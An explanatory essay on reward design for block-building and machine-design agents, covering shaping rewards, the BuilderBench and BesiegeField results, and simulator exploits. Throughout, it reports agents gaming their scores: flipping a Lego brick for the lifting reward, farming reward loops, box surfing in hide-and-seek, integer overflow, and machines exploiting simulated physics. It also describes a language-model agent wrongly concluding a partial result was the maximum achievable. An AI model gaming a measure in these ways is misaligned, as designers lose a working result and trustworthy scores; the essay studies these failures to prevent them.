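Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, used the same game and did train a model on the results. Their test environment, BesiegeField, gives each machine the reward

R = v × P

where v is 1 if the machine is valid and 0 otherwise, and P measures performance. A valid machine is one that the game can assemble without its parts running into each other. For driving, P is the distance that the machine's first block travels in the target direction. If the machine sheds parts along the way, it loses nothing as long as that block keeps moving.

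For throwing, the aim is to launch a boulder a long way. A reward for distance alone would also pay a machine that carried the boulder or let it roll. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues put a wall around the building area, required the boulder to rise above 3 metres, and set

P = h × d

where h is the boulder's greatest height and d its greatest horizontal distance.

These measures deal with rolling and carrying, but multiplying by height also changes which throw is best. If a boulder leaves the ground at speed u and angle θ, then without air resistance

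h = u² sin²θ / 2g

d = u² sin 2θ / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Distance alone is greatest at 45°. The product h × d is proportional to sin³θ cos θ, which is greatest at 60°. At that angle, the boulder lands 13% shorter but earns 30% more reward. Nobody is harmed by a catapult that aims too high, and the models weren't good enough for the difference to matter. A better optimiser would find it, though, and the designer who wanted distance would get a high lob.

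### A score or a description?

A language model can use a written account of what went wrong as well as a score. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps by having six models revise their catapults. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 9.7 with only the score and 15.7 with a fuller report, which included the boulder's path and details such as which part broke and when. Claude Opus 4 improved from 5.8 to 9.1 with the report, and two other models also did better. But Doubao Seed 1.6 did about equally well either way, and OpenAI's o3 did worse with the report, averaging 5.3 instead of 7.1. The averages with full reports cover only two to six working machines per model, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

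A low score indicates that one catapult is worse than another, but not that its arm snapped or that the boulder left too late. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the score, so training on P discards the information about how a catapult failed.

### The best machine and the average machine

For the training experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, on 9,982 machine designs generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make the reward less sparse. They then ran reinforcement learning with the rewards above and compared 50 machines from the original model with 50 from the final one.

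In driving, the best machine's score rose from 19.1 to 45.7, but the average only rose from 4.97 to 5.05. In throwing, the best score rose from 2.41 to 7.14 and the average from 0.06 to 0.14. Dividing 7.14 by 50 gives 0.14, so one of the 50 catapults accounts for nearly all of the final throwing average.

The best score out of 50 is unreliable because it depends on one machine. A version of the model trained on throwing but never on driving also produced a driving machine that scored 43.7. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned something general about design, but it could also be luck. Their training curves do show the best score rising over time, which is evidence of some real improvement.

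Improving only the best machine may be enough for a designer. If simulation takes little compute, the designer can generate many machines, test them all and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of training based on this idea, in which the best machine in each group provides most of the learning signal, and it found high-scoring designs more effectively.

The designs also became less varied during training. As one measure of variety, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one catapult's tree of parts into another's. The average was 15.7 among catapults by human players. Among catapults from one training run, it fell from 10.9 near the start to 2.4 at the end. The model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of a design it already had and rarely found a new mechanism. The reward has no term for variety, so the model gets no extra reward for continuing to produce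 a second kind of design.

Newer systems have improved on some of these scores. Codex 5.5, a coding agent from OpenAI, averaged 48.0 in driving after revisions when it could look at images, compared with 30.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In throwing, it averaged 5.9, compared with Gemini's 15.7. Each of these averages also comes from a handful of machines.

### The case for measured outcomes

Rewards based on how a structure performs leave things out, but they need no human marker and apply the same test to every design. Xia and colleagues ran each of nine models 64 times on each of nine tasks, and a script tested all 5,184 attempts. Anyone with the game and the code can run the test again.

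These rewards are also hard to earn with a design that only sounds or looks right. Zhang and colleagues found that models often described a sensible mechanism and then attached a part in the wrong place or facing the wrong way. Someone marking the description might well have given it a good score, even though the machine would not have moved the boulder. Some machines that looked right also failed in simulation, while some odd-looking ones did very well. If the goal is a machine that works, this is a strong reason to score its measured performance and ignore its description and appearance.

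Whether scoring is quick depends on the test, as BrickGPT's 15 minutes per design shows. A more basic limit is that somebody has to choose what to measure, as with the toy-car bridge. For one of their training examples, Zhang and colleagues wrote the objective that a tower must keep a heavy block 15 metres up for 5 seconds without collapsing. This is easy to score because they had already reduced the tower's purpose to a height and a time. Each such choice can change which design is best, as the price of glue and the height term did.

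A machine can also achieve the measured outcome in the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues say that some of the odd-looking machines scored well by exploiting the physical dynamics of the environment. A high score doesn't show whether an unusual catapult is sound or would work only in Besiege.

| Task | Reward or score | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, Bapst and colleagues | 1 per matching block, minus 0.5 per sticky block | Match with a drawing | Usefulness, stability margin |
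| Connecting, Bapst and colleagues | 1 per target touched, glue free | Reach | Strength without perfect glue, material |
| Covering and Covering Hard, Bapst and colleagues | Sheltered length, minus 2 or 0.5 per sticky block | Cover from above | Walls, loads, knocks |
| Magnetic blocks, Ghasemipour and colleagues | Closeness to the blueprint, plus terms for right and wrong connections | Match with a blueprint | Usefulness, which way up it is |
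| Toy bricks, Pun and colleagues | No score; a veto on unstable designs | Whether the design passes a stability check | How far it is from falling |
| Bridge, Xia and colleagues | Load at which the cargo sinks into the gap | Strength in the middle | Crossing, side loads, impact, clearance |
| Vehicle, Xia and colleagues | Greatest distance reached | Range | Stopping at the target, returning |
| Driving, Zhang and colleagues | Distance travelled by the first block | Progress in one direction | Damage to the rest of the machine |
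| Throwing, Zhang and colleagues | Height times distance, if above 3 metres | A high, long throw | Accuracy, distance for its own sake |

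## How does paying for partial progress by formula go wrong?

Sparse rewards rarely teach an agent to build, so designers also reward partial progress, meaning how far an unfinished structure has come towards the goal. The smooth field in Wang and colleagues' tasks is one example.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested how much an agent depends on rewards for partial progress. A simulated robot arm has to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. In the sparse version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at which one brick sits on the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents learned to stack the brick when they started with it already in the gripper, and they learned to lift it when lifting had a separate reward. But when both bricks started on the table and only stacking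 was rewarded, the agents made no progress, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it.

Popov and colleagues then added rewards for the earlier stages: 0.125 when the fingers are around the brick, and 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table. With the lifting reward alone, agents learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward sped this up, but they still got no further than grasping. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly, from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its destination. Without this gradual increase, nothing guided the agents from grasping the brick to stacking it. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

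### The flipped brick

Several earlier versions of this reward had failed. Popov and colleagues reasoned that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But the program measured the brick's height at one reference point, and one version used the wrong point. The agent could raise that point and collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

This is the Lego example that Krakovna and colleagues made well known. They wrote that the agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, and people often retell the story as if a higher face earned more. One of them later clarified, in reply to a reader, that the reward was a fixed amount given once the bottom face was above 3 cm. Popov and colleagues' own list of rewards also gives a fixed amount, 0.25. Flipping the brick over on the table therefore earned the full grasping reward. If the reward had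 kept rising with height, the agent would have gained by putting the upside-down brick on top of the other one.

In another version, the agent picked up the brick properly but wouldn't stack it. Popov and colleagues explain that the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. For a rough calculation that ignores discounting, suppose 100 steps remain. Holding on to the brick is worth 100 × 0.25, or 25. A stacked brick is worth nearly 100, but a failed attempt could leave the brick where the arm can't recover it, which is worth close to nothing. Letting go then has the higher expected reward only if it works more than about one time in four. A half-trained agent succeeds less often than that, and it gets no practice at stacking if it never lets go.

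### Farming one block

In all of these cases, stacking the bricks still earned the most reward, so a better learner could have learned to do it. A reward for partial progress can also make finishing the task earn less than leaving it unfinished, and then a better learner only finds the wrong behaviour sooner.

Take the five-block bridge again, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for every block the agent places. Suppose the agent can also lift a block back out, which earns nothing, and the episode ends when the bridge stands. Finishing in five moves earns

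1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 4.5

An agent that places one block, removes it and places it again, forever, gets its reward on every other move:

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

Even with the obvious fix, a completion bonus of 5, building the bridge still yields less reward than the loop. The bonus comes on the fifth move, so its discounted value is 5 × 0.95⁴, or about 4.1, which brings the bridge's total to 8.6.

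A bonus of just over 7 would make finishing worth more than this loop, but the agent can earn 11.6 by placing four blocks and then repeatedly lifting and replacing the fourth. To make the agent place the fifth block, the bonus has to exceed about 8.7. That threshold depends on the discount factor, and at 0.99 it rises to nearly 49. A long build needs a discount factor close to 1, because otherwise the finished structure is worth almost nothing at the start. The designer of a long build therefore needs a much bigger bonus, and has to recalculate it whenever the task changes.

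Agents do find such loops. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal.

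### Paying for the difference

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of whatever the task itself pays. This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls.

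For the bridge, let Φ be the number of blocks in place. Placing the first block earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and removing it earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The removal comes one move later, so its discounted value is −0.95. The two rewards cancel, and the loop that earned 10.3 now earns 0.

The same thing happens on any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its extra rewards add up to

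[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential along the way cancels like this, as the sections of a telescope slide into each other, and after n moves only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). That depends only on where the agent started, so shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The same policies are best with or without it, and Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

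If an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent is rewarded for having five blocks in place whether or not they form a bridge. So the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The last block of the bridge then has a shaping reward of 0.95 × 0 − 4 = −4. This doesn't discourage the agent from finishing, because if it stops at four blocks, every idle move has a shaping reward of 0.95 × 4 − 4 = −0.2, and over time these also add up to −4, without the bonus for finishing.

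| What the agent does | 1 per block | 1 per block, plus 5 for finishing | Potential-based, plus 5 for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and removes one block forever | 10.3 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Places four, then lifts and replaces the fourth forever | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Finishes the bridge in five moves | 4.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about how the task works. Without that knowledge, any other addition, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a bad policy optimal in some task. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lacked this form.

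### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any potential, even a useless one, so the designer still has to find a good one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would earn from there. For the bridge with a bonus of 5, a state with k blocks correctly in place is worth 5 × 0.95⁴⁻ᵏ. With that as the potential, every right move earns exactly 0 and every wrong move earns less, so the agent only has to look one move ahead. But to calculate the value of every possible arrangement of blocks, including the botched ones, the designer would have to know the best way to continue from each, which is what the agent was supposed to learn. A block count is a poor substitute because it gives a heap of four blocks the same potential as four-fifths of a bridge, although the heap has to be taken apart first.

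Learning may also remain slow. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential built into its estimates of each action's value. Both make the same updates throughout training. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are good, and the agent has to unlearn a bad guess from experience.

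Even a sensible potential can penalize progress. If the potential is the number of blocks placed and the discount factor is 0.95, placing a block when n are already there gives a shaping reward of 0.95 − 0.05n. This is positive for every block in a five-block bridge, but in a long wall the 20th block gives zero and the 21st gives −0.05. Placing the 21st is still better than standing idle, which gives −1, but an agent whose estimates all start at zero will respond to the small loss by trying something else. Subtracting the wall's total number of blocks from the potential fixes this by making the reward for each placement positive. The subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, so you can't tell from the theorem that it is needed.

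The guarantee is only that shaping preserves what was optimal under the designer's original reward. If the completion bonus goes to anything that spans the gap, including a pile too rough for a toy car, the pile is optimal before shaping and stays optimal after it. In Popov and colleagues' task, a potential with the wrong reference point would still reward the flip at first, but the agent could no longer earn more by leaving the brick upside down.

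Popov and colleagues found that changing where episodes begin can remove the need for shaping. They used a controller that could already stack the bricks, and started each episode at a random point along one of its attempts. Some episodes began with the brick nearly in place, where even clumsy movements might complete the stack. With only the sparse reward, every agent learned the full task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. For the bridge, this would mean starting some episodes with four blocks already standing. The method requires someone or something that can already build the structure.

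### Distance to a blueprint

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare et al., revised 2026) shows what a measure of partial progress can miss in a blueprint task, where such progress seems easy to measure.

For agents trained from scratch, the reward that Ghugare and colleagues base on each cube's distance from its matched target is

R = Σ (1 − tanh dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the distance from cube i to its target. The function tanh is 0 at zero distance and levels off at 1, so each cube earns close to 1 when it is in place and close to 0 when it is very far away. It doesn't matter which cube goes where, because the program redoes the matching at every step to keep the total distance as small as possible.

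*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which rewards the current value of a progress measure at every step, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in that measure. *BuilderBench* uses direct shaping. Lifting a cube and putting it back earns nothing extra, so an agent can't farm reward by repeating the move. But the episode has to continue after the structure is complete. Otherwise, an agent with four of five cubes in place could wait and collect about 4 per step, worth 80 in total at a discount factor of 0.95, instead of finishing for a single reward of 5.

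The formula also penalizes small distances from the target very little. In the T-shaped puzzle described earlier, two cubes should sit side by side on a third. If the agent lays all three in a row on the table, each outer cube is about 4.5 cm from its target. If distances are in metres, as elsewhere in the benchmark, the formula as written gives this row 2.91 out of 3, only 3% less than the finished T.

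Ghugare and colleagues trained agents this way on tasks with up to four cubes. Success fell to zero as the structures grew larger and more complex. In the 2025 version, no algorithm succeeded at any task with more than four cubes. The researchers mainly blame poor exploration and the amount of experience the algorithms need. They didn't test other rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from the formula.

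They also tested agents built on language models, which were not trained on the reward. These agents read a table that lists positions and shows which cubes are at their targets, then issue commands such as "pick up this cube and place it there". Their progress measure is the fraction of blocks in the right place. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger set-up gave each agent three episodes per task and let it keep notes between episodes.

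With notes, the agents solved over 90% of the easy tasks, which mostly need one correct placement after another. Almost none of the agents solved any of the 27 hard tasks. The best, which used Gemini 3 Flash, solved two according to the results chart, although the text mentions a single exception. Each model had one run per setting. The agents placed some blocks correctly on the hard tasks, so their progress scores were well above their success rates, but that doesn't mean they were close to a solution, as the T shows.

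### Two blocks out of three

The T stands only if the agent turns the bottom cube by about 45 degrees. The turn helps because the base's contact with each upper cube then extends further out. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) describes the turn as giving the cubes more surface to rest on, but by a direct calculation, each upper cube touches slightly less of the base than before, about 7.3 square centimetres instead of 8.

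The turn changes neither progress measure, because *BuilderBench* defines its targets by the centres of the cubes, and a cube that turns on the spot keeps its centre in place. An agent that works out this key step gets no feedback on it until an upper cube stays up.

Holding a cube in the air, by contrast, scores immediately. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 spent its first episode trying to put an upper cube on the unturned base, and failed three times. In one attempt, the cube slid off and landed on the table beside the base. The agent wrote in its notes that the gripper had probably nudged the cube, and that two upper cubes might steady each other once they touched. In fact they wouldn't, because each tips outward, away from the other. By the third episode, the agent had placed the base and was holding one upper cube at its target. It concluded in its notes that the "maximum achievable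 was always 2/3" and recommended looking for a full solution only if time remained.

The reason given in the notes, that the gripper could hold only one cube at a time, is doubtful. The gripper opens to 8.5 cm and two cubes side by side measure 8 cm, so it might have been able to pinch both upper cubes together over the base. A formula that checked only positions would have scored this T three out of three, even though it would collapse as soon as the gripper opened.

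The agent's behaviour shows how a count of blocks can score a dead end as most of a solution. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have produced, because the agent wasn't training on the score. An agent that did train on the fraction would have difficulty learning to stop holding one cube, for much the same reason that Popov and colleagues' agent wouldn't let go of its brick.

A designer can try to rule out holding, as Ghugare and colleagues did with the extra target in their overhang task. When a task specifies a final gripper position, the benchmark's instructions also require the agent to leave its gripper there, which more directly prevents holding.

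Neither rule can apply everywhere, because some tasks require the agent to hold objects. One such task has two targets in mid-air, one above the other, and the solution is to stack two cubes and lift them together. The agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 also failed this task. It first looked for an invisible base beneath the targets, and later used one cube as a base for the other, which put one of the two cubes in place. So holding can be either the intended solution or a way of gaming the score, and the designer has to decide which it is for each structure.

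### The leaning tower

The T needs a step that earns nothing. A leaning tower in the same benchmark needs steps that lower the score.

The blueprint has nine cubes, seven in a tower that leans out to one side and two on the floor. After building the base, the agent has to place a second-layer cube that would fall without support. It puts a spare cube underneath as a scaffold, adds two more cubes as counterweights to hold the overhanging one down, and then removes the scaffold to use in the tower. The third layer leans out further and needs a scaffold two cubes high. After adding more counterweights, the agent removes this scaffold too and moves its cubes to their final positions.

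An agent that seeks quick gains would start by putting two cubes on the floor targets, which raises the fraction in place by two-ninths. If it later needs those cubes for the tall scaffold, it has to pick them up again, and the score drops by two-ninths just as the third layer becomes possible. The distance formula has the same problem, since it penalizes moving a cube away from its target even when the cube is now holding something up.

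Ghugare and colleagues describe an attempt at a leaning staircase that appears to be the same puzzle. The agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.6, stacked the cubes directly, and the tower collapsed. In its notes, the agent attributed the collapse mainly to the gripper hitting the structure. For the next episode, it planned to place all four ground-level cubes first, which would have made the future scaffold unavailable. It did not try a temporary support in any of its three episodes.

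The score can also leave out counterweights. The overhang task has five cubes but targets for only three. The other two have to balance the rest, so placing them correctly doesn't increase the number of targets filled.

Potential-based shaping solves only part of this. If the potential is the number of cubes in place, the gains and losses cancel over the whole build, and the finished tower remains the best outcome. But the agent loses reward as soon as it builds the scaffold and regains it many moves later, if it ever finishes. During training it will mostly see the losses. A better potential would give credit for a scaffold under an overhang and remove that credit once the counterweights are on, but the designer would have to know the solution to write it. Ghugare and colleagues deliberately included a few structures that they couldn't build themselves. Even for the others, a person watching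 the build might recognise the scaffold as progress without being able to write the rule, which is one reason researchers have asked people to draw progress curves by hand.

### Newer models

The language models in these tests date from early 2026 or before. In the 2025 version of *BuilderBench*, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could even describe a correct plan for any of five tasks, including the T and the leaning tower. Stronger models have since come out, and other results suggest they plan much better than they handle objects.

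On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that the model did very well on tasks that required knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. On *LMBuild* (2026), which tests whether models can generate structures that are buildable and functional, GPT-6 Astra scored between 50.0 and 88.5 on the four levels.

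The T mostly needs one idea, so a current model may well solve it. The leaning tower also takes a long series of accurate placements around a structure that is barely standing, so it is harder to predict how the newest models will do. Better control software can greatly improve results with the same model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with modified ones.

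The same article covers a November 2026 test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average score of 71.0 out of 100, but it completed only 61 of 100 attempts. The scores include partial credit, so if each completed attempt earned full marks, the 39 failures averaged about 26 points. Some of that credit may reflect real progress, but the average doesn't show whether the robot was nearly done or stuck in any given attempt.

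## How do agents exploit the simulated physics?

Suppose the designer of the five-block bridge improves the reward, so that the agent earns 1 when a simulated toy car reaches the far ledge and nothing for blocks in the gap. During training, the agent places a block so that it slightly overlaps the car. The simulator pushes the two apart so hard that the car flies over the gap and lands on the far ledge. The agent earns the reward without building a bridge. This example is invented, but researchers have reported several similar real ones.

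### Wrong reward or wrong world?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, separates two kinds of failure. In the first, the agent stays within the intended rules of its world and exploits a poor measure of success, as the heap-building agent did. In the second, the measure is right, but the agent satisfies it through a flaw or omission in the world itself. This second kind of failure is a simulator exploit when the flaw is in the simulated physics.

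One way to tell a faulty reward from a faulty simulator is to imagine the same behaviour with real objects. A real arm could flip a Lego brick and earn the reward for lifting it, so that reward was wrong. Real blocks don't repel toy cars, so in the bridge example the error is in the simulator.

By this test, one of the most famous stories about virtual creatures isn't a simulator exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in 1994. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs, keeps the best and makes altered copies of them, so the score acts as a reward. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and moved by falling over.

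A rigid pole of height H that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by H/2. Over ten seconds, its average speed is H/20, so without any muscles a 2-metre pole scores 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre pole scores 1. A real pole would do the same. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some evolved into long poles with heavy heads. These creatures kicked their foot off the ground and swung it upwards while falling head first, and they scored nearly ten times better than the ones that really jumped.

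Some exploits could be classified as either flaws in the environment or bad rewards. The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes agents that learned to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II by running out of the area in which the training program controlled them, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, so the collection lists it as a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues say they would have listed it under bad rewards if the fix had been a penalty.

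### Forts, ramps and box surfing

The best-known simulator exploits in construction come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in MuJoCo, in a play area with randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earn 1 if the seekers can see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. Neither team is rewarded for building. The hiders have the first 40% of each game to prepare, while the seekers can't move and neither team earns any reward.

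After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to jump in from a ramp. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought that would be the last development. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort.

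In the game, an agent moves by applying a force to its own body, and the program allows this whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent grips the box under its feet, the force moves both. A person standing on a box couldn't move it this way, because the force that moves the person forwards would push the box backwards. The exploit was possible because the designers left out the rule that a push needs something to push against, not because of MuJoCo's contact calculations.

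The hiders found exploits too. According to Dharna and colleagues, an early version of the game had no outer boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and backed away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

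The hiders eventually countered box surfing by locking every box before they built, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Competition therefore limited the exploit without a fix to the physics, but an agent that builds bridges alone has no opponent to counter its exploits.

It is also unclear how much the hiders learned about building in general. When Baker and colleagues gave them a separate task, building a shelter around a fixed cylinder, the hiders learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

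### Energy from nowhere

Some exploits depend on how a simulator advances time in short steps. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, his program used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for ordinary motion. But some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

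A part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. In the simplest form of Euler's method, each step of length h updates the position x and the speed v as follows:

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

Here ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values gives

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E

A real spring without friction would keep the same energy, but here the energy grows at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains about 48% more energy in a second. At five swings a second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold in the same time. Many current engines avoid this steady growth by updating the position with the new velocity instead of the old one.

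Time steps also let objects overlap. A block falling at 2 metres per second moves 2 cm in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be just above a 4 cm cube at one step and halfway into it at the next. The engine then has to push them apart. If it treats the contact as a spring, the spring releases energy that nothing ever spent on compressing it. Without damping, an overlap of depth d throws the block up by

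d² / 2δ

where δ is how far the block sinks into the contact when it rests under its own weight. If δ is 0.1 mm, an overlap of 2 mm throws the block up 2 cm, and an overlap of 1 cm throws it half a metre. Engines use damping and other limits to reduce this effect.

The soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and colleagues moved by exploiting overlaps between their bodies and the ground. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues explain that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact. The resulting upward push made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. In response, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the program chose the time step. In Sims's jumping experiments, creatures evolved to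 knock two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

Agents have fewer ways to exploit the simulated physics when a structure only has to stand still. The risk is greater in tasks scored on motion, such as throwing a boulder, and in tasks where the program places blocks directly, because it can make them overlap, which real blocks can't do.

Agents can also exploit errors in the simulator's arithmetic. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored them higher for causing less mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the program scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

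### Missing failures and missing collisions

A simulator can also omit failures or obstacles that a real structure would face. For example, the glue in Bapst and colleagues' tasks never fails. If an agent could use it to attach blocks to a riverbank, a bridge deck of any length would stay up while supported at only one end.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BrickSim*, show what a simulator needs before Lego can come apart. Their program holds joined bricks rigidly together in the physics engine, then calculates at every step how the load spreads through the studs. At each point where a stud touches its hole, it computes

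u = (|Fₜ| + Fₐ) / μ(Fᵣ + F₀)

The top line is the load that friction must resist, where Fₐ pulls the bricks apart and Fₜ twists them. The bottom line is the friction available, where F₀ is the grip from snapping the bricks together, Fᵣ is any further change in pressure on the stud, and μ is the friction coefficient. A connection with u above 1 at any point is overloaded. The program breaks the most overloaded connection and the fewest other overloaded connections needed to split the structure.

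A simulator without that grip makes the opposite mistake. Wen and colleagues show a Lego assembly that stands in reality but gradually collapses in MuJoCo. An agent learns to avoid designs that the simulator wrongly fails, so the designer loses some good options, perhaps without noticing. But training steers the agent towards designs that the simulator wrongly passes, so even a rare mistake of this kind can dominate the results.

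Designers sometimes leave out collisions on purpose. *Evolution of linkages for prototyping of linkage based robots* (2023) describes walking mechanisms that researchers evolved in a two-dimensional simulation where beams could pass through each other. To build one from Lego Technic, a person had to put the overlapping beams on separate layers. The robot's plastic body also needed a metal rod to stiffen it.

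An accidental omission is harder to repair. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who worked with William Punch to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

If the simulator is a neural network trained to predict what happens next, nobody can check its rules for omissions. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. In some runs, the agent stopped the monsters from ever firing by moving in ways that would not have worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent tends to reach situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. A network trained on videos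 of ordinary block towers would presumably also make wrong predictions about unusual ones.

Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data haven't removed these problems and can make them worse. There is less evidence about language models that design structures, apart from the odd-looking Besiege machines that Zhang and colleagues described.

### Tests that end too soon

A structure can also pass a test by falling slowly. Suppose an agent stands a half-metre post upright on a knife edge. If the post starts at a small tilt θ₀, its tilt after t seconds is roughly

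θ = θ₀ cosh(λt), with λ = √(3g/2L)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the length of the post. Here λ is about 5.4 per second. A post that starts 0.1 degrees off leans by 10 degrees after about one second. But a program can place the post to within a billionth of a degree, and then it takes about four seconds to lean by even one degree. It would easily pass the two-second settling test that Li, Leonardis and Fritz used for their towers.

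Each extra second of testing means the post has to start more than 200 times closer to vertical to pass, but a post that starts exactly vertical passes a test of any length.

### Lego structures that stood

In the late 1990s, Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack evolved Lego structures in a simulator and then built some of them. The simulator calculated forces but not motion. It treated each connection between bricks as a joint that gives way under too much torque, or turning force. Funes and Pollack measured the strength of real Lego joints of different sizes and found that joints with more studs are stronger. They then subtracted 20% from each measurement as a safety margin.

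A structure passes if the program can find some way to carry all the weight through the joints to the ground without overloading any joint. If the measurements are right, a structure that barely passes could carry 25% more than the calculated load. Because the program searches for balancing forces, the test in principle has the same weakness as rigid-block equilibrium.

In the simplest task, which Funes describes in *Reaching a target point*, a structure grows from a plate fixed to a table and scores higher the closer it gets to a target. A target off to the side produced a bridge, a more distant one a longer bridge, and one below the plate a descending scaffold. The first bridge held its own weight on the laboratory table. Brandeis University's *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects* shows a working Lego crane with an arm evolved to lift half a kilogram.

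In *Evolving three-dimensional Lego structures*, Funes (2001) tried to evolve a table ten bricks tall that could hold 50 grams anywhere on its surface. The score rewarded height, then coverage of the surface, then strength, then using fewer bricks. A structure earned points for one stage only after completing the one before. The first attempt never covered the whole surface. *Problems defining the fitness function* attributes this partly to a score that barely distinguished 1.9 points from 2.0, which gave structures little advantage for finishing the stage. After Funes stretched the scale exponentially, the search produced a table, and he built it.

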